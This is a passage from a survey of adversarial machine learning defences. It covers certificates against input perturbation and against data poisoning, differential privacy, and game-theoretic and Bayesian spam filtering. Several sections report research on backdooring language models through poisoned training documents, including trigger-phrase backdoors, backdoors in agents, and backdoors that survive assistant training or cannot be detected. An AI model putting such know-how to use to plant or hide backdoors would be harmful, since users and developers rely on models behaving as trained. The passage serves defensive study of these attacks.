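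The dispute is therefore about the threat model, and there the critics have the better case. A certificate for the overall size of a change gives only weak guarantees under other measures. Cullen and colleagues give the general rule that, for an image with $d$ values, a radius of $r$ in overall size guarantees only $r/\sqrt{d}$ per value. This is how a radius of 1.16 became three quarters of a step. Rotating a photograph slightly or shifting it sideways by a pixel changes thousands of values at once and usually lies far outside any certified radius, though a person would hardly notice. Researchers favour overall size largely because they can prove things about it. Their theorems are true, but they don't address the problem of a defender who faces a different kind of attack.

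Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, since a radius shows where not to look for adversarial examples. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This may slow an attacker who can only submit inputs. But an attacker who has the model can compute the certificates, and under Kerckhoffs' principle the defender should assume the attacker has it.

Supporters of certificates can fairly say that none of this is new. Brau and colleagues, whose team includes Biggio, state in their tutorial that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. They also report a problem in the certificates themselves, which the usual reply doesn't cover. The theorems concern real numbers, but a certifier is a program that works with rounded ones. When Tobler and colleagues wrote a formally verified certifier for Lipschitz networks, they found exploitable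 errors in the reference code for GloRo, a well-known method. In one demonstration, the faulty code certified a model on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although the model had adversarial examples within that distance.

One source of such errors is the standard procedure for estimating how much a layer stretches its input. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so if the defender stops the procedure early, $L$ is too small and the radius is too large. Underestimating each layer by 1% in a 32-layer network inflates the radius by more than a third. Methods that approach the true value from above avoid this, and a defender who relies on certificates should use one, preferably in a certifier whose code somebody has verified.

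For the limit of 8 units on CIFAR-10, a defender today must choose between a network with a proof for 35.3% of images and one that classifies 73.71% correctly under the best known attacks. Most defenders should choose the second. The first is better when a single failure would be very serious and the perturbation set describes something real, such as the known error range of a sensor. Even then, if an attacker has corrupted the training data, the defender may have a valid proof that the attacker's chosen answer is stable.

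## Proofs against corrupted training data and leaked records

The certificates described so far start from a finished model and bound what an attacker can do by altering its inputs. An attacker can also act before the model is finished, for example by publishing a web page that ends up in the training data. A proof against this attack must treat the training set as the input and show that altering it would not change the model's answer. Nobody can retrain a model on every dataset an attacker might have produced, so researchers design the training to limit how much any one record can matter. They either train many small models and use each record in only one of them, or train a single model with enough random noise to mask the effect of any one record.

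### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, confine records as follows:

1. Compute a hash of each training record, a number that depends on that record alone, and use it to assign the record to one of $k$ parts. For images, they simply added up the pixel values.
2. Train a separate model on each part. Sort the records and fix the random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.
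3. Let all $k$ models classify the input, and return the class with the most votes.

Inserting or deleting a record changes one part, so it changes one model and at most one vote. This holds because a hash assigns each record to its part. If records were assigned by position, with the first thousand in one part and the next thousand in another, a single insertion at the top of the list would shift every later record and could change every part.

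Suppose the leading class gets $n_1$ votes and the runner-up gets $n_2$. The most an attacker can do with one record is move a vote from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The answer therefore survives any

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions and deletions, where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 if the leader does, and the brackets mean rounding down. Take 250 models that vote 180 to 40, with the other 30 votes scattered. After 70 bad records, the count is 110 to 110. The vote tolerates 70 records if the leader wins ties and 69 if it doesn't. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because the new version may land in a different part, so the same vote tolerates about 35 altered records.

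The defender can compute all this from a dataset that may already be poisoned. If an attacker inserted at most 69 records, the clean dataset is within 69 changes of the poisoned one, so training on the clean dataset would have produced the same answer. The argument works for any input, including one that contains a backdoor's trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not be able to fool a model trained on clean data, since that would be an evasion attack.

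### Why small parts make weak models

With $k$ models, the certificate can never exceed $k/2$ records, so a defender wants many parts. But each model then learns from only $1/k$ of the data. Levine and Feizi's results show how expensive this is:

| Data | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned records tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
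| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

(The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still both correct and certified. The vote in the bottom row is right on fewer than half to begin with.)

Handwritten digits are easy enough to classify that 3,000 models can reach the correct answer by majority vote even though each one is inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 shrinks the certificate, because models that are often wrong also disagree with each other, which narrows the gap in votes between the top two classes.

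*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that this cost is mostly unavoidable. The conjecture is that if even the best learner needs $n$ clean examples to get an input right, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones. Partition voting would then be within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models need as few examples as possible to learn.

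The easiest way to reduce the number of examples each model needs is to assume that the attacker can't change some of the data. If the attacker can change only the labels, every model can learn from all the images and needs labels only for its own part of the training set. Under this assumption, Levine and Feizi's vote of 1,000 models reaches 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerates 392 changed labels.

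In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) trust a pretrained language model instead. They split 50,000 examples of an agent calling software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. When the copies voted on which tool to call, they chose the right one 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to obtain a different valid call, which is close to the most that a vote of 500 models can guarantee. Running the 500 models one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

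Free text is much harder to certify, because changing one token (a word or piece of a word) affects every token after it. When Ghitu and Wicker used 20 models trained on human preferences, the basic vote certified only about the first six tokens of an answer against a single poisoned example. But in a test with 10% of the preference data poisoned, the vote cut the success rate of one backdoor from 48.9% to 5.7%, even though that is far more poisoning than 20 models could certify against.

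These certificates are weak partly because their proof assumes that one bad record can make a model answer anything. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces that assumption with an exact calculation of how many changed labels each model can withstand. With this calculation, a vote of 10 models on CIFAR-10 tolerated up to 26.5% more changed labels than a vote of 1,000 models did under the old assumption. The calculation applies to idealised networks of infinite width, and only to changes in labels, so it doesn't yet help someone who trains a language model on web pages.

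### Backdoors from 250 documents

People used to measure an attacker's power over training data by the percentage of it the attacker controlled. This made large models seem safer, since even 0.1% of a huge training set is more text than most attackers could place there. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

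They trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, the usual rule of thumb for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor was a harmless one, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

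The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues also varied the clean data in fine-tuning from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the number of clean ones.

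They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that backdoors can survive assistant training, and that they persisted more strongly in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 4 billion parameters. Poisoning without a trigger seems to fade more. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), planted text made models favour one answer over another. Instruction tuning left about 40% of that effect in a model with 65 million parameters but less than 15% in one with 1.3 billion. Backdoors may last longer because ordinary training often affects a model's general preferences but almost never includes the trigger.

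A certificate against backdoors should state the number of poisoned examples it tolerates. "Robust to 0.5% poisoning" fairly describes Ghitu and Wicker's 249 examples out of 50,000, but with a dataset of five million, their 500 models would still tolerate at most 250 examples, or 0.005%. A fraction is more suitable when the attacker wants to make the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) that this general damage grows roughly as a power of the poisoned fraction.

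A partition certificate against 250 documents needs at least 500 models. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens, so each part would hold 520 million, enough for a model of about 26 million parameters by the same rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Five hundred models of that size would be a poor substitute for the original. The number of parts needn't grow with the dataset, so a corpus a hundred times larger would allow reasonably capable models. But attackers can also post more than 250 documents, and a larger corpus gives them more places to post them.

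The certificate is probably very pessimistic. It assumes one document is enough to control a model, while 100 documents failed against every model Souly and colleagues trained. If 100 documents also failed against the small models, an attacker would need over 100 in each of about 250 parts, or more than 25,000 in total. Proving this would require something like Mohgaonkar and colleagues' calculation for real language models. Searching the finished model for a backdoor isn't a reliable substitute, since some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

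### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy began as a way to publish statistics about people without exposing any one of them. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be a training procedure that uses random noise. It is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $O$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

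If $\delta$ is zero, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^\varepsilon$. A small positive $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions.

For example, suppose an attacker thinks there is an even chance that a hospital used a certain patient's file to train a model. By Bayes' rule, studying the model can multiply the odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon = 1$, the odds rise from 1:1 to at most 2.7:1, so the attacker can become at most 73% sure. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the limit is 52.5%, and at $\varepsilon = 8$ it is 99.97%, which gives the patient almost no protection. The guarantee covers only what the file itself adds. If the model shows that smokers often get lung cancer, an insurer can draw conclusions about a smoker whose file the hospital never used.

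The standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD. It computes the gradient for each record separately, shortens any gradient above a fixed length, averages them, adds Gaussian noise, and then updates the parameters. Shortening the gradients limits how much one record can change the model, and the noise hides the remaining influence. A separate calculation gives the total $\varepsilon$ over all the steps.

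Researchers often cite differential privacy as an example of a principled guarantee. It doesn't depend on a particular attack. It covers anything that anyone can compute from the model, by known or unknown methods, even if the attacker knows the training code and every record except the one being protected. Only the random noise has to stay secret, so the guarantee satisfies Kerckhoffs' principle. It also composes. If a hospital releases two models trained on the same files, each with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the pair has an $\varepsilon$ of at most 1. The defender can adjust $\varepsilon$ to choose how much accuracy to give up for how much protection.

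These proofs also have a more natural threat model than certificates for images. For a hospital database, it is natural to assume that one record may change in any way at all, whereas it is debatable whether a limit of 8 units per pixel describes a real attacker.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) treats adding noise during training and adding noise to the input as two differentially private steps. It uses composition to combine their bounds into one certificate against an attacker who changes both the training data and the input. Its experiments use only MNIST and CIFAR-10. Guarantees don't always combine this well, because privacy and robustness can conflict.

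### How fast the protection against poisoning fades

A training procedure that barely reacts to any one record must also barely react to one poisoned record. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a bound by changing the dataset one record at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of the attacker's desired result by at most $e^\varepsilon$, so with $\delta = 0$,

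$$\Pr[\text{success after } k \text{ changes}] \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{success with clean data}].$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the result the attacker wants would occur with probability 0.1% on clean data, ten poisoned records can raise that probability to at most 0.27%. With fifty records the bound is 15%, and with seventy it exceeds 100% and provides no guarantee. The bound weakens exponentially with the number of poisoned records, whereas a partition vote loses two votes of its margin per record.

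With $\varepsilon = 2$, the value in the best-known private language model, the guarantee allows seven inserted records to turn a one-in-a-million result into a certainty. To keep the multiplier on a result's probability to at most $e$ for 250 records, a defender would need an $\varepsilon$ of 0.004. Differential privacy therefore gives a useful proof against only a handful of poisoned records. It may protect better in practice, because the attacks that Ma and colleagues tried achieved less than the bound allows.

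### The cost in accuracy

Private training quickly becomes computationally demanding. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 778 million parameters to find the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The best private model was usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one, because the computation went into averaging over very large batches of records to dilute the noise. Past a certain point, extra computation brought almost no improvement without more data or a larger $\varepsilon$.

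Google used this work to build a one-billion-parameter model. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes it as the largest open language model trained privately from the start. The model's privacy guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$ with a $\delta$ of about one in ten billion. The team tested about a million training samples and could not get the model to reproduce any of them, while every earlier Gemma model reproduced some. But the model scored 51.8% on a test of easy science questions, where the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size scored 71.3%, and 11.2% against 39.8% on trivia. Some of the gap may be due to Gemma 3's newer training recipe. The team compares the private model's performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

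The trivia score suggests that private training leaves a model with less factual knowledge. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's and 39.1% of those from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that can't have seen those articles. VaultGemma filled gaps in its knowledge with false statements instead of leaving out what it hadn't learned.

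They also trained a small pretrained model on made-up facts. Without privacy, it learned facts that appeared once per pass over 15 passes through the data. At an $\varepsilon$ of 13 or less, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. The thresholds will differ for larger models and datasets, but some loss of rare facts follows from the definition of differential privacy, which limits how much the model can depend on any one record, even if that record is the only source of a fact.

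Privately fine-tuning an existing model harms performance less than privately training one from scratch. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) privately fine-tuned GPT-2 on clinical notes and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 26.6 at $\varepsilon = 6.37$ and 33.1 at $\varepsilon = 0.22$, both well below the original model's. Ordinary fine-tuning had made the model noticeably better on notes it had trained on than on other notes, which is the difference membership inference exploits. Private training shrank that difference to 0.1 or less, even at $\varepsilon = 6.37$, where the formal guarantee would let an attacker become 99.8% sure that a note was in the training data. As with poisoning, the measured protection was much stronger than the proven protection. But private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, not what the original model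 had already memorised.

### What counts as a record

All of these guarantees are stated in terms of records, and what counts as a record is clear in a hospital but not on the web. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, cut after the team had sampled documents and packed them together. One sequence may contain several short documents, and a long document may be spread over many sequences. The sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. Someone whose page was included seven times has a combined $\varepsilon$ of up to 14, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of up to 1.2 million.

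A defender can choose to protect a larger unit than a single sequence, such as everything one person contributes. McKenna and colleagues assume that each person contributes one sequence, but note that their analysis also works when people contribute several, as long as the guarantee is defined per person. That suits messages from an app's users, where the company knows who wrote what, but web text isn't labeled by author.

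Poisoning certificates have the same difficulty, since one attacker can write many pages and other sites may copy them. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partition voting to records that depend on one another, such as the accounts and links of a social network. The proof still works if changing one item can't move another to a different part, but if one change can affect $d$ parts, the number of tolerated changes falls by a factor of up to $d$. For web text, a defender could hash by website, so that all of a site's pages go into one part and the certificate gives the number of hostile websites tolerated. This seems closer to what defenders want to know, although an attacker can register several sites, and anyone can write on some sites, like Wikipedia.

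No choice of unit works as well for privacy. If fifty people each post someone's home address on a different website, a guarantee that covers one page, one author or one site at a time still leaves the other forty-nine copies in the data. The training procedure can't distinguish the address from a public fact that the model is supposed to learn.

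## The case for modelling the attacker: games and Bayesian decision theory

Worst-case training and certificates account for what an attacker can change, but not what the attacker wants. A spammer could get an advertisement past a filter by replacing every word, but the new text would no longer sell anything. Some researchers therefore want the defender to consider the attacker's aims, costs and limited knowledge, forecast which attacks are likely, and choose the defence that does best against them.

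### A game with costs on both sides

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which the attacker gains points for each spam message that gets through and loses points for each change to a message. For each message that the filter would block, the attacker looks for the changes that get it through with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss doesn't exceed the gain from delivery. In one experiment, the attacker gained 20 points for a delivered message and lost 1 for each added word, so the attacker would add up to 20 words.

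The defender uses a naive Bayes filter, which has to estimate how probable a given message is among spam. The attacker's changes alter that probability. Let $A(x)$ be the message that the attacker sends in place of $x$. The probability of an observed message $x'$ is then the total probability of all the originals that the attacker would turn into it:

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam}).$$

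Dalvi and colleagues tested a filter that uses this formula on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. In the results below, blocking a legitimate message counts ten times as much as missing a spam message.

| Filter and attack | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no attack | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
| Attack-aware filter, added words | 93 | 0 |
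| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Attack-aware filter, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

When the attacker added words, the attack-aware filter did slightly better than the ordinary filter did with no attack. Dalvi and colleagues explain that spammers now rarely send a message unaltered, so a message with no sign of alteration is more likely to be legitimate. But the test was easy because the attack was not adaptive. The simulated attacker didn't know that the defender had changed filters, so it kept trying to fool the old one.

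### Prediction games

Spammers can often probe a filter before they design their messages. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. The defender commits to a filter with weights $w$. The attacker sees the weights and replaces a sample of messages with an altered sample $D'$. Each side has its own cost function, and the defender solves

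$$\min_{w}\; \max_{D' \in R(w)} c_{\text{def}}(w, D'), \qquad R(w) = \arg\min_{D'} \, c_{\text{att}}(w, D').$$

The expression on the right is the attacker's problem, where $R(w)$ contains the altered samples that minimize the attacker's objective, given the filter. The expression on the left is the defender's problem of finding the weights that minimize the defender's objective after the attacker has responded. If several responses are equally good for the attacker, the defender takes the maximum over them and so prepares for the most harmful one.

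When the attacker's loss is the negative of the defender's, this becomes a min-max objective like that of adversarial training. Usually it isn't. Suppose an email provider using Filter 1 loses 2 if spammers reword their messages and 10 if they trick the filter into blocking legitimate mail, while with Filter 2 it loses 4 and 6. A defender who minimizes the worst-case loss chooses Filter 2, because the most it can lose is 6. But a spammer gains nothing by getting other people's mail blocked, so a defender who models the spammer's goals expects rewording and chooses Filter 1, which reduces the loss from 4 to 2. If the attacker is instead a rival company that wants the service to fail, the defender who chose Filter 1 loses 10.

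Two-level problems are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear, but Brückner and Scheffer found an easier special case. They assume that the attacker can move a message anywhere in feature space, with a penalty of $\rho/2$ times the squared distance. In the simplest version, the attacker minimizes the sum of this penalty and the message's spam score. The best response then moves every message by $-w/\rho$, which lowers every score by the same amount, $\|w\|^2/\rho$. The defender can put this response into the training objective and solve one problem instead of two.

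They trained filters on 400 old messages at a time and tested them on later mail from the same source, using four collections. A version with a more realistic attacker cost significantly beat a version with a worst-case attacker in 48 of 80 comparisons and lost in 9. Against a different worst-case method, it won 30 and lost 18. This is useful evidence because real spammers wrote the later messages, although they weren't responding to these particular filters. In the one collection that covered about three months, the game-based filters had little advantage over ordinary ones, probably because spam had hardly changed. The advantage also shrank as the training set grew, while the extra computation increased.

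A different game applies if the attacker can't see the filter before acting. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, have both sides move at once and look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices $(w^*, D^*)$ from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \, c_{\text{def}}(w, D^*), \qquad D^* = \arg\min_{D'} \, c_{\text{att}}(w^*, D').$$

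They list four conditions under which a rational attacker would play such an equilibrium. Both sides must move simultaneously, each must know both cost functions and all the available moves, each must minimize its own cost, and there must be only one equilibrium. If there are two, the defender may play one while the attacker plays the other, and both may do arbitrarily badly. Uniqueness is also difficult to prove. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) gave conditions for it, but Kanzow found a flaw in the proof, and the 2012 paper contains a corrected theorem.

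### Why common knowledge is a poor assumption in security

These games assume some form of common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, and knows that the other side knows its own. An email provider would have to know what a delivered message is worth to a spammer and what each change to the message costs the spammer. In the simultaneous game, the spammer would also have to know how the provider weighs missed spam against blocked mail.

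Attackers and defenders both have good reason to hide this information. Brückner and colleagues note that email providers and credit card companies don't publish full descriptions of their security measures. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that full knowledge was unlikely in practice, but hoped that each side could make a rough guess. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly.

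Treating a rough guess as certain can leave a gap in the defence. The filter of Dalvi and colleagues assumes that no spammer will add more than 20 words, because delivery is worth 20. If delivery is worth 25, some spammers will add 23 words, and the filter's formula omits those altered messages from its count of spam.

Game theorists have a standard way to include uncertainty, which John Harsanyi introduced in the 1960s. Each player has a private "type" that determines its aims, and the other player knows only how probable each type is. But the method assumes that both players start from the same probabilities and know that they do. Rios Insua and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic too, since a bank and a fraudster have no reason to agree about how common each type of fraudster is.

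### Adversarial risk analysis

Rios Insua and colleagues propose to give advice only to the defender. The defender treats the attacker's choice as an uncertain event, and forecasts it by imagining many possible attackers and working out what each would do. They call this adversarial risk analysis. They applied it to machine learning in general in 2020, and again in a journal version, *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives* (2023). It has three steps:

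1. Put probability distributions on the attacker's utilities and beliefs. For the profit from a delivered message, the defender states a best guess and how far off it might be. Another distribution covers how likely the attacker thinks the filter is to block an altered message.
2. Simulate the best attacks. Draw one value from each distribution, which gives one possible attacker, and compute the attack that this attacker would prefer. After many repetitions, the share of attackers who prefer attack $a$ is the forecast probability $p(a \mid d)$, where $d$ is the defence they face.
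3. Choose the defence with the highest expected utility. If $u(d,a)$ is the defender's utility when defence $d$ meets attack $a$, the choice is

$$d^* = \arg\max_d \sum_a p(a \mid d)\, u(d,a).$$

Common knowledge is the special case in which the defender is certain of every value in the first step. All the simulated attackers are then identical, so one attack has probability 1 and the rest have probability 0.

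The attacker's beliefs are the hardest part to specify. A spammer's expectations of the filter depend on what the spammer thinks the defender expects from spammers, and so on without end. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, suggest following this chain until the defender has no more information, then using a distribution that favours no particular answer. As a shortcut, they assume that the attacker's estimate of the chance of being caught is close to the defender's own, with some random variation.

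### A worked example with one word

Suppose that 40% of mail is spam, and that a certain innocent word appears in 50% of honest mail and 5% of untouched spam. Let $q$ be the share of spammers who add the word where it is missing. Then the word appears in the 5% of spam that had it anyway and in a share $q$ of the other 95%. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{spam} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{0.4\,(0.05 + 0.95q)}{0.4\,(0.05 + 0.95q) + 0.6 \times 0.5}.$$

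If half of spammers add the word, this is $0.21/0.51$, or 41%. The table shows how the best decision changes with the defender's belief about $q$, for a filter that uses only this word and weights both kinds of mistake equally.

| Spammers who add the word | Chance of spam with the word | Chance of spam without it | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 56% | Block mail without the word |
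| Half | 41% | 39% | Let everything through |
| All | 57% | 0% | Block mail with the word |

The word is evidence that a message is honest if few spammers add it, and evidence of spam if nearly all do. The filter's decision changes when the share of spammers who add the word reaches about 21%, and again at about 74%. The decision also depends on the defender's utilities. If blocking honest mail is ten times as bad as missing spam, the filter should block a message only if the chance of spam is above 91%, so it lets everything through in all three cases.

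To forecast $q$, the defender has to estimate how often adding the word is profitable for a spammer. Suppose that delivery of a batch of messages is worth between 0 and 10 dollars to a spammer, with all values equally likely, and that adding the word costs 1 dollar in lost sales. The defender thinks it equally likely that a spammer expects the word to raise the chance of delivery by 20 percentage points or by 60. If the spammer expects a gain of 20 points, adding the word is profitable only when the batch is worth more than 5 dollars, which is true for half of spammers. If the spammer expects 60 points, the batch only has to be worth more than 1.67 dollars, which is true for 83%. The forecast for $q$ is the average, 67%. A message with the word then has a 48% chance of being spam, and the filter lets it through. If the defender were sure that spammers expected a gain of 60 points, the chance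 would be 53% and the filter would block the message.

### From one word to a whole filter

ACRA, Naveiro and colleagues' version for classifiers, does the same calculation for whole messages, adding up the probabilities of all the originals that a spammer might have turned into the message received. Rios Insua and colleagues tested it on the spam data where adding one word had cut an ordinary filter's accuracy from 0.886 to 0.761. Under that attack, ACRA's accuracy was 0.919, and it missed 17.7% of the spam.

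ACRA was thus more accurate under attack than the ordinary filter was on unaltered mail. Its share of missed spam was only slightly lower than the ordinary filter's 19%, so most of the improvement must come from blocking less legitimate mail. Dalvi and colleagues had found the same benefit, and the one-word example shows how it can arise. When many spammers add the word, mail without it becomes less suspicious. But ACRA requires the defender to list the possible attacks, and in this test the attacker could only add a single word.

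ACRA also works only with classifiers that model how probable each message is within each class, which most neural networks don't do. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) extends it to any classifier that outputs class probabilities. The method draws a plausible original input, simulates what an attacker would do to it, and keeps the original only if the result matches the input that arrived. Once it has enough originals, it averages the classifier's probabilities for them.

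The computation this requires grows quickly with the number of features. Gallego and colleagues describe a malware classifier with 76 yes-or-no features, whose accuracy falls from 69% to 42% when an attacker can change four of them. The 76 features have more than $10^{22}$ possible combinations, so a simulated file will seldom match the observed one exactly. The method can accept near matches or compare summaries of the files, but the result is then only approximate. For large neural networks, Gallego and colleagues simulate the attacks during training instead.

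### The stochastic channel

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) develops this idea into a general theory. It represents the attacker as a stochastic channel $p(x' \mid x, \theta)$, the probability that an attacker facing a model with parameters $\theta$ turns the input $x$ into $x'$. The defender can use the channel either in training or when an input arrives.

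In training, the defender minimizes the average loss over attacks drawn from the channel:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(\cdot \mid x,\theta)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x'), y)\big].$$

The formula uses a single set of parameters for readability, whereas Arce and colleagues learn a probability distribution over parameters. If the channel always produces the worst input in the perturbation set, the inner average equals the maximum, and the formula becomes the min-max objective. Adversarial training is therefore the limiting case in which the defender is certain that the attacker will find the worst input.

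When an input arrives, the defender can instead reason backwards to the inputs it may have come from, and average the model's predictions over them:

$$p(y \mid x') = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(x \mid x', \theta)\, dx.$$

If the channel adds Gaussian noise and the defender has no reason to favour one original over another, the possible originals follow a Gaussian distribution centred on $x'$, and averaging over them amounts to randomised smoothing. The smoothing certificate depends on the properties of the noise, so a defender who uses another channel doesn't automatically get one.

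Arce and colleagues tested several channels on handwritten digits, with a limit of 2 on the overall size of the change. These are the accuracies:

| Defence | Unaltered images | One-step attack | 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| Adversarial training with one-step attacks | 87% | 44% | 14% |
| One-step attacks plus random noise | 96% | 81% | 67% |
| A random mixture of attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% |
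| Attacks generated by a second network | 96% | 81% | 60% |
| Reasoning backwards from each input | 89% | 83% | 81% |

They also tested models that predict a number, using data about wine quality. The strongest attack raised an undefended model's typical error from 0.75 to 22.47. One-step adversarial training reduced the error under that attack to 8.60, and training against attacks from a second network reduced it to 0.96.

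The comparison with adversarial training is unfair because the baseline trained only on one-step attacks, and such training can fail completely against a stronger attack. The second and third rows of the table are a fairer comparison, since both defences use one-step attacks and leave half of each training batch unaltered. Adding noise raised accuracy under the 50-step attack from 14% to 67%, probably because it widens the narrow range of changes that a one-step attack makes. This is good evidence for adding randomness to a weak attack in training, but the experiment can't show whether a stochastic channel beats adversarial training on stronger attacks.

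The 81% in the last row needs even more caution because all the test attacks followed gradients, so it may partly reflect hidden gradients. The method also requires keeping the whole training set available and comparing every new input with it, so Arce and colleagues concentrated on the training-time defences.

### Wrong beliefs and attackers who adapt

The one-word example shows how much a wrong belief about the attacker can increase errors. A defender who expects no attack blocks mail that lacks the word. That filter misclassifies about 32% of mail if the belief is right, and about 70% if every spammer adds the word. Letting everything through misclassifies about 40% whatever spammers do.

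Supporters can reply that a defender doesn't have to be sure. A defender who expects anywhere from 21% to 74% of spammers to add the word will let everything through, which is also the choice with the best worst case. Rios Insua and colleagues cite Ekin and colleagues, who found that solutions based on single guesses about the attacker can be unstable, while those that allow for uncertainty tend to be more stable. A worst-case defender has beliefs too, since a perturbation set amounts to a belief that attackers will never submit anything outside it. But that belief is easier to state and check than a forecast of spammers' profits, which may combine many guesses.

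Attackers also respond to the defence. If spammers can add the word freely, they will do so as soon as the filter treats it as a sign of legitimate email. The filter then learns to treat it as a sign of spam, spammers stop adding it, and the cycle starts again. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides play repeatedly, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels, because words that counted as signs of legitimate email in one round counted as signs of spam in the next, then switched back. In the example, the only stable outcome is a filter that ignores the word, so the defender benefits from it only until spammers adapt.

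The formula for adversarial risk analysis accounts for one response by the attacker, because the forecast $p(a \mid d)$ depends on the chosen defence. For longer contests, Rios Insua and colleagues let the defender keep several models of the attacker and update the probability of each model after every move. They tried a simpler version on the game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way, but both do badly if neither gives way. A program that tracked its opponent's past moves learned to stand firm while the opponent gave way, but the opponent was a simple learning program that didn't model the other player. An attacker who also models the defender would be harder to exploit, and the defender would have to guess how many steps ahead that attacker thinks.

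The most serious objection is that good expected performance doesn't guarantee anything about the worst case. Uncertainty alone doesn't make a Bayesian defender cautious. Suppose one defender is sure that half of spammers add the word, and another thinks that either all or none do, with equal probability. Both calculate a 41% chance that a message with the word is spam, so they make the same decision, although the second faces a much wider range of outcomes.

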